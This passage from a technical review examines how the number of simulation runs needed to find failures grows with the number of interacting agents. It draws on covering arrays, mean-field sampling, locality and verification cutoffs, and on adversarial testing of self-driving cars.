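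The disadvantage is that agents with the same observations must have the same probabilities of acting. Kuba and colleagues show the cost with a game for an even number of agents, each of which picks 0 or 1. The team is rewarded only if the first half picks one number and the second half picks the other. With separate policies, the agents can do this every time. With a shared policy that picks 1 with probability *x*, they succeed with probability

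2 · *x*^(*m*/2) · (1 − *x*)^(*m*/2).

This probability is largest at *x* = 1/2, where it equals 2/2ᵐ. At best, ten agents succeed once in 512 attempts, and thirty agents succeed once in 537 million.

The loss is this large because specific agents have to take specific actions. If any half of the agents could be the ones to pick 1, a shared policy would succeed 25% of the time with ten agents and 14% with thirty. If a failure occurs when exactly one of thirty pilots dives, and it can be any of them, a shared policy can produce it in 37% of runs by having each pilot dive with probability 1/30. Sharing is therefore most likely to miss failures in which particular agents have to take different roles.

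Agents that share a policy can take different roles if they observe different things. Two pilots on opposite sides of an airliner usually have different observations, so the policy can make one climb and the other dive. Four cars that arrive at a symmetrical crossroads at the same moment may all observe the same scene. The tester can add an identification number to each car's observations so that the network can treat the cars differently, but the network then has to learn each car's role separately, which loses some of the saving from sharing. Different kinds of agents cause a related problem, since the same output might mean "brake" for a car and "step into the road" for a pedestrian. *Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a shared policy that ignores such differences can also do exponentially worse as agents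 are added.

Sharing one network among the agents can make it easier to find the failure that needs every agent to deviate. A search over whole policies then has only two simple ones to test in that game, "always deviate" and "never deviate", and the first causes the failure at once. But many learners explore by letting each agent draw its own action at random, so thirty agents with the same network still deviate together only about once in a billion runs.

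Separate policies allow any division of roles, but training them at the same time can lower the reward. Kuba and colleagues give an example in which two agents each pick a number and the reward is the product of the two. Suppose their averages are −0.25 and 0.25, so the average reward is −0.06. The first agent raises its average by 1 because its partner's is positive, while the second lowers its own by 1 because its partner's is negative. The averages are now 0.75 and −0.75, and the average reward has fallen to −0.56. If the second agent had updated after the first, it would have raised its average to 1.25, and the average reward would have risen to 0.94.

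Kuba and colleagues therefore update the agents one after another, and each update takes the earlier ones into account. They prove that the joint reward never falls from one round of updates to the next. This prevents the agents from undoing each other's progress, but it does not help thirty agents that have all stopped deviating, because the first to change would still gain nothing.

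## Which kinds of structure avoid exponential growth?

In the worst case, where the tester knows nothing about how the agents affect one another, the number of runs needed to find the best joint disturbance grows exponentially with the number of agents. But a tester may have reason to believe that failures involve only a few agents, that the agents are interchangeable, or that each agent affects only its neighbours. Any of these assumptions, if true, can make the growth much slower than exponential.

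### Failures that need only a few agents

Suppose that each of three pilots either flies on or dives. There are eight combinations in total, but four runs are enough to cover all four combinations for every pair of pilots. In one run nobody dives, and in each of the others a different pair dives while the remaining pilot flies on. For pilots 1 and 2, these runs include both flying on, only pilot 1 diving, only pilot 2 diving, and both diving. The same holds for the other two pairs.

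For *m* agents with *a* options each, a covering array is a set of simulation runs that includes every combination of options for every group of *k* agents. If particular choices by some group of *k* agents always cause a failure, whatever the other agents do, at least one run in the array will produce that failure.

The array needs at least *aᵏ* runs, because each run tests only one combination for any given group. To find out how many are enough, Sarkar and Colbourn (2018), in *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays*, start with *N* runs in which every agent chooses at random. A particular combination of *k* choices occurs in a run with probability 1/*aᵏ*. There are C(*m*, *k*) groups with *aᵏ* combinations each, so the average number of combinations that never occur is

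C(*m*, *k*) · *aᵏ* · (1 − 1/*aᵏ*)ᴺ.

They then add one run for each missing combination. With the best choice of *N*, the total is about

*aᵏ* · (ln C(*m*, *k*) + 1) runs.

Thirty agents with seven options each have 21,315 possible combinations of choices by two agents. After 295 random runs, about 49 of these combinations have not appeared, and 49 more runs cover them, for a total of 344. This total grows only logarithmically with the number of agents, so 1,000 agents would need just 685 runs. The number of runs now grows exponentially with *k*, the number of choices in each combination, instead of *m*, the number of agents.

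These arrays give each agent one choice for the whole run. If the agents can make a new choice at every time step, each combination of an agent and a time step counts as a separate factor. Thirty agents and 50 steps make 1,500 factors:

| Choices that must coincide, *k* | Lower limit, 7ᵏ | Runs, one choice per agent | Runs, one choice per agent and step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 344 | 725 |
| 3 | 343 | 3,189 | 7,243 |
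| 4 | 2,401 | 27,000 | 65,000 |
| 6 | 117,649 | 1.7 million | 4.5 million |
| All combinations | – | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10¹²⁶⁷ |

The numbers of runs for *k* from 2 to 6 are upper bounds, and Sarkar and Colbourn note that other construction methods usually produce smaller arrays. Some of those methods record every combination, which takes a lot of memory. With 54 factors, three options each and *k* = 6, there are 18.8 billion combinations.

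In the last column, *k* counts choices, not agents. If a collision requires two cars to brake hard for three steps each, that is six choices, and the array needs 4.5 million runs. The tester could instead give each car a single manoeuvre that lasts three steps and can start at any of the 50 steps. Each car then has 301 options, counting "no disturbance", and only two choices have to coincide, which takes about 640,000 runs. But no car can do two different things in the same run.

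The choice of factors therefore determines what the array guarantees. *M³-Test* (2026) makes this point about AI models that answer questions about pictures. It tests them by altering both the picture and the question. If the altered picture is one factor and the altered question is another, covering all pairs means testing every altered picture with every altered question. If the type of alteration and its strength are separate factors, a smaller array covers all pairs, but some altered pictures and questions are never tested together.

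### Are failures really that simple?

Reports of software faults suggest that *k* is usually small. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of several software projects in which testing all pairs of inputs or settings would have detected over 70% of faults, and testing all triples about 90%. It also cites a study in which testing all groups of six was enough to detect nearly all faults. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (Tzanakis, 2017) cites a review of fifteen years of medical device recalls, in which testing all pairs would have caught 97% of the defects, triples 99%, and groups of four all of them. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Dougherty, Green and Kim, 2023) reports that pairs detect only about half of faults, but that groups of six detect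 over 99%.

These figures cover only faults that somebody found, and faults that need many factors are harder to find. The figures may also not apply to interacting agents. A software setting usually stays the same while the program runs, but agents react to each other, so disturbing one can change what many others do. However, *k* counts only the disturbances the search has to choose, not the reactions that follow. If one pilot's dive makes ten aircraft swerve and two of them collide, *k* is still 1.

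The closest evidence on interacting agents comes from networks of computers that must agree on a shared record even if some of them misbehave. *Twins* (2020) reproduced known attacks on such networks using four to seven computers, four to seven rounds, and a network split into two or three parts. This suggests that small groups are enough to expose many failures, but the attacks were already known, and the paper leaves open whether larger networks would reveal more, because they produce too many scenarios to run. Overload failures are an exception to low interaction order, since three agents, for example, will not overload a controller that can handle twenty requests at once.

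### How other disturbances hide a failure

A covering array can also miss a simple failure because other agents prevent it. In a random run with seven equally likely options per agent, about 24 of the 28 agents outside the pair are disturbed too. If each of those 24 agents has a 5% chance of preventing the failure, it occurs in only 29% of the runs that contain the right pair of choices. If the chance is 20%, the failure occurs in about one in 200 of those runs.

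The tester can prevent other disturbances from interfering by disturbing only two agents per run. With one choice per agent, this takes 15,841 runs, compared with 344 for the covering array. With disturbances at any of 50 steps, it takes about 40 million runs, compared with 725. The covering array needs fewer runs because each run tests 435 pairs of agents at once, but this also means that other disturbances can interfere with any given pair.

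As a compromise, the array can contain each combination several times. Dougherty and colleagues build such arrays for systems with noisy measurements, but repetition also helps here if the bystanders choose differently each time. If a failure occurs in 29% of the runs with the right combination, it has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in nine such runs.

Failures that are easy to find can also hide harder ones. Suppose that each of the thirty agents has one option out of seven that causes a failure by itself. Only about 1% of random runs avoid all thirty, so an array of 344 runs contains three or four that could show whether a pair of options causes a failure. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) formally defines this problem. A set of combinations masks another combination if every permitted test that contains that combination also contains a member of the set. If every member of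 the set causes a failure, no test can show whether the masked combination does too.

Once a run fails, the tester still has to find which choices caused the failure. Dougherty and colleagues construct "locating arrays", in which the pattern of failing runs identifies the cause. These are much harder to build. For 20 factors with three options each, locating up to two faulty pairs means comparing more than a trillion pairs of possible explanations. If the simulator can reproduce runs, the tester can more easily find the cause by replaying the failing run and removing one agent's disturbance at a time, restoring it only if the failure disappears. With 26 disturbed agents, one pass takes 26 replays and usually leaves a small group of disturbances that still causes the failure, though not necessarily the smallest such group.

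### Interchangeable agents

If all the agents are identical and in the same situation, it doesn't matter which of them brakes and which turns, only how many do each. The number of different cases is then

C(*m* + *a* − 1, *a* − 1).

To see why, write the agents as *m* dots in a row and place *a* − 1 dividers among them. The dots before the first divider are the agents that choose option one, those between the first and second dividers choose option two, and so on. Every arrangement of dots and dividers is one case. For seven options, the number of cases grows only as the sixth power of the number of agents:

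| Disturbed agents, *m* | Distinct agents, 7ᵐ | Interchangeable agents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 210 |
| 10 | 282,475,249 | 8,008 |
| 30 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,947,792 |
| 100 | 3.2 × 10⁸⁴ | 1.7 billion |

A search benefits from this only if it chooses the counts directly. Independent random choices produce the failure that needs all thirty agents to deviate only once in a billion runs. A search that first chooses how many agents deviate has 31 cases to try.

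This saving shrinks quickly as the agents become less alike. If fifteen of the thirty are cars and fifteen are lorries, each group has 54,264 cases, and the total is 2.9 billion, about 1,500 times as many as for thirty identical agents. If all thirty are different, the total is 7³⁰ again.

Identical agents also stop being interchangeable once they are in different places. The tester can still count the agents with each combination of position and option, but this creates far more categories. With 100 positions and seven options there are 700 categories, and thirty agents can be distributed among them in 1.6 × 10⁵³ ways. That is far fewer than the 2.3 × 10⁸⁵ ways for distinct agents, but still too many to search in full. Symmetry reduces the count by at most a factor of *m*!, the number of ways to reorder the *m* agents. It removes the exponential growth only if the number of categories stays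 fixed as agents are added.

### Mean-field methods and sampled agents

Mean-field methods apply this idea to learning. An agent learns to respond to the share of agents in each state, rather than to every other agent separately. For identical agents this loses nothing, because the expected reward depends only on those shares. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) reports that the data needed grows roughly as *n* to the power *Z*, where *n* is the number of agents and *Z* is the number of states times the number of options. This is polynomial in *n*, but even ten states and seven options give a power of 70.

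Anand and colleagues therefore learn from a sample. Their model has one "global" agent and *n* identical "local" agents, all working towards the same reward. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a sample size *h*, and learn the best policy for a small system with the global agent and only *h* local agents.
2. At each step of a real run, let the global agent pick *h* local agents at random and act as if no others existed.
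3. Let each local agent do the same with *h* − 1 randomly chosen others.

Like an opinion poll, a random sample of *h* agents has roughly the same mix of states as the whole population, and its accuracy depends mainly on its size. Anand and colleagues prove that the expected total reward falls short of the best possible by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√*h*, however large the population *n* is. The data needed also depends on *h* instead of *n*. For samples of five agents with ten states and seven options each, it is proportional to 70⁵, or about 1.7 billion, times the number of states and options of the global agent.

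The guarantee is weak for small groups. Like most of this theory, it uses discounted rewards, so a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. With thirty local agents that have ten states and seven options each, a global agent with seven options, a reward of at most 1 per step, and γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward can't exceed 10. But the bound on the shortfall is about 16, even if the sample contains all thirty agents. In experiments, the policies improved as the sample grew, so the method can work better than the bound suggests.

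For failure search, the form of the reward is a bigger obstacle. In this model, the local agents affect each other only through the global agent's decisions, and the reward is an average of terms that each depend on a single local agent. Such a reward can't represent a collision between two drones. Sampling would also be a poor way to find one. If two drones among 1,000 are about to collide, a random sample of 100 includes both only about 1% of the time. The approach is better suited to failures that depend on the crowd as a whole, such as congestion.

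*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) studies a global agent that can only ever observe *h* local agents. Its method alternates between improving the global agent's policy and improving the policy that the local agents share. This leads to an approximate Nash equilibrium, with an error that again shrinks roughly as 1/√*h*. As with other equilibrium learners, the result can miss a failure that requires both policies to change together.

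These models can include agents of different types if the type is part of the agent's state. Anand and colleagues calculate that, with a sample size proportional to log *n*, the data needed stays polynomial if the number of types grows no faster than log *n* / log log *n*. This quantity is only about 5 for a million agents, although the result leaves out a constant factor.

### Agents that affect only their neighbours

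A driver in a traffic jam reacts to the cars directly in front and behind, and hardly at all to a car a kilometre away. In *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, Qu, Wierman and Li (2019) model this kind of local interaction as a network in which each agent's next state depends only on its own action, its current state and the current states of its neighbours. Their examples are wireless networks, epidemics and traffic lights.

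In such a network, influence travels at most one link per time step. Take two situations that are identical within κ links of some agent and differ only further away. The difference can't affect that agent's rewards for the first κ steps. Later rewards are discounted, so if each is at most *r*, the agent's expected total reward in the two situations differs by at most

*r* · γ^(κ+1) / (1 − γ).

Qu, Wierman and Li call this fading of influence with distance exponential decay. It lets each agent estimate its future reward well while ignoring everything more than κ links away, so the amount of computation depends on the number of agents within κ links, not on the total. If agents settle quickly into the same long-run behaviour wherever they start, influence fades faster, and the factor by which it shrinks per link drops from γ to a smaller number ρ.

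How much this saves depends on ρ and on the shape of the network. The table shows how many cars an agent has to consider if distant influence must fall below 1% of its maximum:

| Influence left after each link, ρ | Links to consider, κ | Cars in a single lane | Cars on a square grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 13 | 85 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 25 | 313 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 87 | 3,785 |

Locality helps a lot with thirty cars in a lane at ρ = 0.3, but hardly at all at 0.7. On a grid, where each car has four neighbours, thirty cars are too few to benefit much even at 0.3. Locality is therefore most useful for hundreds of agents that influence each other weakly. Even then, the number of joint choices grows exponentially with the size of the neighbourhood. If each car has seven options, seven cars have 823,543 joint choices and 25 cars have 1.3 × 10²¹.

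The decay that comes from discounting doesn't help a tester much, because a crash at step 50 is as bad as one at step 5. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020) study what happens without discounting. In general, distant agents can then matter as much as near ones, and some networks encode problems such as graph colouring, for which nobody knows an efficient method. But influence still decays if the agents affect each other weakly enough. For each agent, they measure how much a change in each neighbour's state can alter the probabilities of the agent's next state, then add these effects to the effect of the agent's own state and action. If the sum is at most some ρ below 1 for every agent, influence shrinks by a factor of ρ per link.

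Ordinary vehicle simulators don't meet this condition. A car's next position follows almost exactly from its current position and speed, so changing the current position is certain to change the next one. The car's influence on itself is therefore 1, which makes the sum at least 1. Influence may still fade with distance in such a simulator, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### When cascades break the decay

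The epidemic model of Qu, Wierman and Li shows how decay can break down. Suppose each person has four neighbours, an infected neighbour passes on the infection with probability *b* per step, and an infected person recovers with probability 0.5 per step. Each neighbour's influence is *b* and the person's influence on themselves is 0.5, so the sum is 0.5 + 4*b*, which is below 1 if *b* is below 0.125. When *b* is 0.125, an infected person infects about one neighbour on average before recovering. Outbreaks die out near their source if *b* is below this value, but if *b* is well above it, a single infection can spread through the whole network, and the state of a distant person matters.

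Chain reactions among aircraft avoiding each other have a similar threshold, called the critical density. As traffic density approaches this threshold, a tester has to simulate a larger region to capture the effects of a disturbance. A local search is therefore least reliable in dense traffic, where chain reactions are most likely to cause failures.

Communication can also create long-distance influence. The proof of decay in *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) requires each agent to act only on its own state and those of its neighbours. Aircraft that broadcast their plans on a shared radio frequency don't meet this requirement, because any one can affect all the others by overloading the frequency. The theory also assumes a fixed network, but vehicles change neighbours as they move. To be safe, the tester would have to link every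 pair of vehicles that could meet during the run, which may be every pair in the simulation.

Even where decay holds, the learning method in Qu, Wierman and Li only approaches a policy that small changes can't improve. Like the equilibrium learners, it can therefore miss a failure that requires many neighbours to deviate together.

### When a small number of agents settles the question

For some systems, researchers can prove that checking a few agents is enough to cover any number of them. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) defines a cutoff as a number *c* such that a property holds for *c* agents exactly when it holds for every larger number. Cutoff results come from formal verification, which proves that a system can never fail, rather than from simulation.

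*Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues, 2013) studies identical programs that pass a single token around. For example, a program might need the token to use a shared printer. The property to check could be that no two programs ever print at the same time, which involves two programs. If the programs in the system form a ring and pass the token in one direction, the cutoff is twice the number of programs in the property, here four. If every program can pass the token to every other, or if they are all connected to one central program, the cutoff is one more than the number in the property, here three.

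Whether two programs in the ring can print at the same time depends on the other programs only because the token may have to pass through them. On each side of the ring, the two programs are linked either directly or through a chain of others, and one program can stand in for a chain of any length. A ring of four is therefore enough for the check, with the two programs and one stand-in on each side. With seven options per program, a ring of four has 2,401 joint choices, compared with 7³⁰ for a ring of thirty.

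Small changes to the system can remove the cutoff. Aminof and colleagues cite a proof that if the token carries just one bit of information, no algorithm can decide whether such rings are safe at every size. They prove a similar result for general networks in which programs can choose where to send the token. The programs can then act together as a computer, with more programs providing more memory. A failure might occur only after a long computation that needs a thousand programs, so testing up to any fixed size could miss it. *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems* (2026) studies a class of algorithms for which a computer can check any one size, but no algorithm can settle all sizes together.

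Identical agents again make the problem easier. *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games* (2026) notes that the problem is often undecidable when agents have individual identities, but that German and Sistla found algorithms for identical agents that communicate in pairs. *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy* (2020) studies whether all such agents can end up in the same given state, which could represent a failure that involves every agent. If no agent has a special role, an efficient algorithm can tell whether this is possible for every group that reaches a certain size, called the cutoff. But the cutoff can be exponentially large in the size of the agents' program, in which case knowing that it exists is of little use for testing a small group.

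*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) presents a method that looks for a cutoff in a given system of identical agents. Its example is a group of robots that move along a track with inaccurate position sensors and must stop in a target zone. The method does not always succeed, because the general problem is undecidable. *Decidability of Verification of Safety Properties of Spatial Families* (2016) is closer to traffic, since it covers agents that move continuously and switch between modes of behaviour. If their interactions are local in a precise sense, a safety property holds for any number of agents if it holds for all groups up to a certain size, which can be calculated from the property and the rules of the system. The agents must follow linear rules of motion, which excludes most realistic vehicle simulators and any agent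 controlled by a neural network.

Knowing the cutoff also isn't enough to predict how many runs a search will need. Four aircraft may be enough to show that two can collide, but they form only six pairs, compared with 435 for thirty. If collisions are rare and equally likely for every pair, random testing takes about 72 times as many runs to find a first collision among four aircraft as among thirty.

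## What have driving experiments measured?

Corso and colleagues made an early direct comparison between a small and a larger number of agents. They tested a self-driving car that has to turn left at a T-junction, onto a road where the other cars have right of way. It judges from the other cars' speeds and turn signals whether it can cross safely. The search may disturb every other car, of which there is one in the first test (*m* = 1) and four in the second (*m* = 4). A failure is any collision involving the car under test.

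### Splitting the scene into pairs

For two cars, Corso and colleagues used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of a run. It gives each state *s* a value *v*(*s*), the probability that a run from there ends in a collision under the nominal distribution. The value is 1 for a collision and 0 for a run that has ended safely. For every other state it is an average over what could happen next:

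*v*(*s*) = sum over all disturbances *x* of Pr(*x* | *s*) · *v*(*s′*),

where *s′* is the state that *x* leads to. The search then picks each disturbance with probability Pr(*x* | *s*) · *v*(*s′*) / *v*(*s*).

Suppose the other car drives on undisturbed with probability 0.976 and speeds up moderately with probability 0.01. The chance of a collision is 0.1% if it drives on and 50% if it speeds up. If its other options are harmless, the value of the state is about 0.006, and 0.005 of this comes from speeding up. The search therefore makes the car speed up 84% of the time instead of 1%.

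With exact values, every run that could still end in a collision would do so, and each failing run would appear as often as it does among natural failures. The frequencies match because multiplying the probabilities along a failing run cancels all the values except the first and the last, which leaves the run's nominal probability divided by the value of the starting state. The runs would therefore follow the failure distribution, which is the ideal choice for importance sampling.

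The method needs a value for every state, so it cannot handle many cars at once. Corso and colleagues rounded each car's position and speed to 15 values each. With two lanes and a turn signal that is on or off, each car has 900 states. Two cars have 810,000 joint states, but five have 5.9 × 10¹⁴. For the five-car scene, they therefore solved four separate problems, each with the car under test and one other car. The four problems have 3.24 million states in total, and this total grows in proportion to the number of disturbed cars.

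Separate pairs leave out how the other cars affect one another. One car may block another, for example, or make the car under test wait until the danger has passed. A small neural network therefore combines the pair values into an estimate for the whole scene:

*v*(*s*) ≈ *w*₀*v*₀ + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + *w*₃*v*₃ + *w*₄*v*₄.

Here *v*₁ to *v*₄ are the values from the four pairs. The weights add up to 1 and depend on the state, so a car that is about to reach the junction can count for more than a distant one. The term *v*₀ is an estimate that the network learns from scratch, for situations that no pair describes well. To train the network, Corso and colleagues ran the full five-car simulation, used the current estimate to choose disturbances, and reweighted the results to match the nominal distribution.

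The search also relied on the limit of one car per step, which left 28 options instead of 2,401.

### From two cars to five

Corso and colleagues compared their search with three simpler methods. Random sampling follows the nominal distribution, uniform sampling picks every option equally often, and the cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts its sampling distribution towards the disturbances that worked best in earlier runs. The last column of each table shows how plausible the disturbances in failing runs were, and values nearer zero mean more plausible disturbances.

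With two cars:

| Method | Failures per run | Runs per failure | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.008 ± 0.003 | 125 | −0.31 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.050 ± 0.007 | 20 | −5.29 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.009 ± 0.003 | 111 | −0.45 |
| Dynamic programming | 0.167 ± 0.012 | 6 | −0.66 |

With five cars:

| Method | Failures per run | Runs per failure | Average log-likelihood |
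|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.0011 ± 0.0003 | 909 | −0.44 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.033 ± 0.002 | 30 | −7.37 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.0027 ± 0.0005 | 370 | −0.44 |
| Dynamic programming on pairs, recombined | 0.222 ± 0.004 | 4.5 | −0.95 |

Random sampling needed about seven times as many runs per failure with five cars as with two, while the search based on pairs needed slightly fewer runs with five cars than with two. The pair-based search's advantage over random sampling grew from a factor of 21 to about 200. A tester who wants any failure, no matter how unlikely, benefits much less from the pair-based search, because uniform sampling found one failure in 30 runs with five cars and needs no preparation.

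Corso and colleagues say they measured each rate over 1,000 runs, but their margins of error for five cars are what 10,000 runs would give. In 1,000 runs with five cars, random sampling would have found only about one failure.

The tables do not show how the effort of finding failures grows with the number of cars, because the two scenes differ in other ways. If each of the four other cars in the five-car scene independently caused a collision as often as the one other car did in the two-car scene, random sampling would have found failures in 3.2% of five-car runs, about 29 times the measured rate. But in a typical two-car run the car under test correctly judges that it can cross ahead of the other car, whereas in a typical five-car run it waits until all four have passed. The two-car test also covered a range of starting positions. If random sampling was also limited to disturbing one car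 per step, each car in the five-car scene was disturbed less often, which would have lowered the failure rate further.

The improvement from 0.167 to 0.222 is also hard to attribute to the extra cars. The two-car search used only dynamic programming, but the five-car search was also trained in the full simulator, which may have corrected errors in the pair values.

The rates don't include the computation used for the dynamic programming and this training. The search saves about 900 runs per failure compared with random sampling. If the preparation for five cars took as much computation as 100,000 runs, the search would need to find about 111 failures before it saved any computation overall.

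The example failures Corso and colleagues describe also suit a search in pairs. With two cars, the other car sped up unexpectedly. With five, one car signalled a turn but drove straight on, and the car under test pulled out too early. Each failure seems to need only one car to deviate, so *k* is probably 1. A failure that needed two cars to deviate together would not appear in any pair, and the network would have to learn it from scratch.

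### One car at a critical moment

On a busy highway, a search could disturb many more cars. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) simulated highway traffic based on recordings of drivers in Michigan. Each second, a car has 33 options: 31 levels of acceleration and a lane change to either side. The eight cars nearest to the vehicle under test therefore have 33⁸, or about 1.4 trillion, combinations of options.

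Their method lets nearly all of these cars behave normally and adjusts at most one at a time:

1. For each car and each of its options, multiply the probability that a driver would choose that option by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the vehicle under test.
2. Add up the products for each car, and select the car with the highest total. If no total is above a threshold, leave all the cars alone.
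3. Draw the selected car's action from a mixture of its normal behaviour and a distribution proportional to its products.

For eight cars this takes 264 products per step, and each further car adds 33. A surrogate, a simple model used in place of the vehicle under test, estimates the chance of a crash.

This method uses importance sampling for one car and plain Monte Carlo for the rest. Feng and colleagues proved that if the choices it adjusts are independent of the others, the variance of the estimate has two parts. One depends only on how well the method samples the choices it adjusts. The other depends on how strongly the choices it does not adjust affect whether a crash occurs. If those choices have little effect on crashes, adding background cars hardly increases the variance.

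If a crash needs two cars to cut in during the same second, the second part can be large. Suppose each car does this with probability 0.001. The method can make one of them cut in almost every time, but the other still does so only once in 1,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues justify the limit with American accident statistics for 2018, in which crashes involving only one or two vehicles accounted for 91.5% of fatal traffic injuries. Their method can also choose different cars at different moments. In one simulated crash, the vehicle under test swerved to avoid a car that cut in, then hit another car that cut in.

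They tested two self-driving systems, each over runs of 400 metres. The method adjusted only about six manoeuvres per mile, out of more than 350 by the eight nearest cars. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took:

| System under test | Runs with normal traffic | Runs with adjusted traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| Learned | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,100 |

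The speed-up differs twelvefold between the two systems in the same traffic, so comparing studies with different vehicles would be a poor way to measure the effect of adding cars.

Feng and colleagues also measured computing time. In a separate set of tests on the rule-based system, testing in normal traffic took 19 hours on 500 processor cores, while testing in adjusted traffic took about 3.3 minutes. Each run with adjusted traffic took about 10% longer, so nearly all the time saved came from needing fewer runs. Preparing the surrogate's crash estimates took another 20 minutes on a desktop computer. Including this step reduces the speed-up in elapsed time from about 350 times to about 50, although a tester can reuse the estimates.

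Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that choosing tests with a surrogate may also underestimate the crash rate, because it rarely selects situations that are dangerous for the real vehicle but safe for the surrogate. They combine several surrogates and adjust their weights as test results come in. Their overtaking scenario has only three vehicles, including the one under test.

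### The curse of rarity

A learner could in principle work out which cars to disturb and when, but the curse of rarity makes this hard because most of its training data would contain no information about crashes. Liu and Feng define this curse in terms of the gradient, the direction in which training changes a neural network. The learner estimates the gradient by averaging over many samples. If only a small share of the samples contains information about crashes, the rest mostly adds noise.

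Liu and Feng prove that, under certain assumptions, an estimate from all the data has at least 10ʳ times the variance of one from only the informative data. The rarity *r* is defined so that the informative share is 10⁻ʳ, which makes the factor one divided by that share. The growth they describe as exponential is exponential in *r*, which is a logarithm. If one sample in a million is informative, the variance is at least a million times as large. Making a vehicle safer makes the problem worse, because dangerous events become rarer.

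The curse of dimensionality limits the usual remedy for the curse of rarity, and vice versa. Importance sampling, the usual remedy for rarity, works poorly with many variables, which according to Liu and Feng is why most tests based on it use short scenes with few moving objects. Deep learning can handle many variables, but crashes are so rare that it has too little signal to learn from.

### Controlling eight cars together

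In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues address the curse of rarity by discarding uninformative data. They call a state uncritical if nothing the controlled cars do there changes the chance of a crash. The training signals for the different actions in such a state average out to zero, so discarding these states removes noise without changing the average direction of training. The method then links each critical state directly to the next, so that the reward for a crash reaches the decisions made in earlier critical states.

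One experiment applied this method to a three-lane highway, where a neural network controlled the eight cars nearest the one being tested. The network chose one of 33 actions for each car every tenth of a second and received a reward of 20 for a crash. An ordinary version of the learning method made no progress. The dense version discarded 99.3% of the time steps, including all the data from 80.5% of the runs, and learned to raise the crash rate.

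Both versions had the same 1.4 trillion joint actions per step, so the size of that space cannot explain why only one of them learned. Some crashes that the dense version found involved several cars. In one, a car cut in from the front right, another moved over from behind on the left, and a third accelerated from behind on the right, so the vehicle under test could not avoid a crash. Here *k* may be 3, but replays with fewer disturbances would be needed to confirm it.

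Feng and colleagues kept the number of cars at eight, so the experiment does not show how the amount of simulation needed to find failures depends on that number. The method also needs a way to recognise critical states. They used an estimate of the chance of a crash within about a second, and the training data omit any dangerous state that such an estimate misses.

### One car at a time again

To estimate crash rates, Feng and colleagues went back to disturbing one car at a time, which kept the training time down. The network now chooses only the probability that the most dangerous car makes an adversarial move, while all the others drive normally. Estimating the crash rate of the rule-based system to within 30% took:

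| Highway | Length of run | Runs with normal traffic | Runs with learned traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 lanes | 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 3 lanes | 400 m | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 |
| 2 lanes | 2 km | 48 million | 24,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 lanes | 2 km | 25 million | 17,000 | 1,500 |
| 2 lanes | 4 km | 29 million | 13,000 | 2,200 |
| 3 lanes | 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
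| 3 lanes | 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |

A third lane leaves room for more cars around the vehicle under test. At each length, tests with three lanes needed fewer runs than tests with two, for both kinds of traffic, and the speed-up stayed between 1,500 and 2,300. This fits the idea that extra agents can make failures easier to find. However, a third lane also changes how cars can overtake and escape, and the method still disturbs only one car at a time.

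The length of the run had a clearer effect. On three lanes, testing in normal traffic took about 40 million kilometres in total, whether each run was 400 metres or 25 kilometres long. Testing in learned traffic took about 18,000 kilometres with the short runs and 45,000 with the long ones, so the method became less efficient as the number of decisions per run grew.

Guidance again helped more with finding a first failure than with estimating the failure probability. In 400-metre runs on the two-lane highway, learned traffic produced a crash in about one run in 312, compared with one in 6.3 million for normal traffic. Learned traffic therefore sped up finding the first crash by a factor of about 20,000, but sped up the estimate by a factor of only 2,100.

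Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks while it received the positions of simulated cars by radio. Estimating its crash rate took 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million for normal traffic. They used simpler models of driver behaviour for these tests, so the larger speed-up does not mean that the method works better outside simulation. All the speed-ups exclude training, which used a cluster of 500 processor cores and collected 60,000 time steps of data per round.

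### Recent methods that disturb several cars

Since 2025, researchers have published several methods that make more than one car act against the vehicle under test. Most avoid searching over all joint disturbances by restricting which cars act or by treating the cars separately.

*Challenger* (2025), which generates videos of dangerous traffic, optimises the path of one hostile car, treats that car as part of the scene, and then optimises the next. The number of searches grows only in proportion to the number of hostile cars, but the first car can help a later one only by chance. *LLM-attacker* (2025) uses several attackers and assumes that the vehicles' future movements are independent, which splits the collision probability into factors that are easier to compute. If a method can score each car separately, three cars with 30 possible paths each require 90 scores instead of 27,000. The independence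 assumption is least reliable when a failure depends on the cars reacting to each other.

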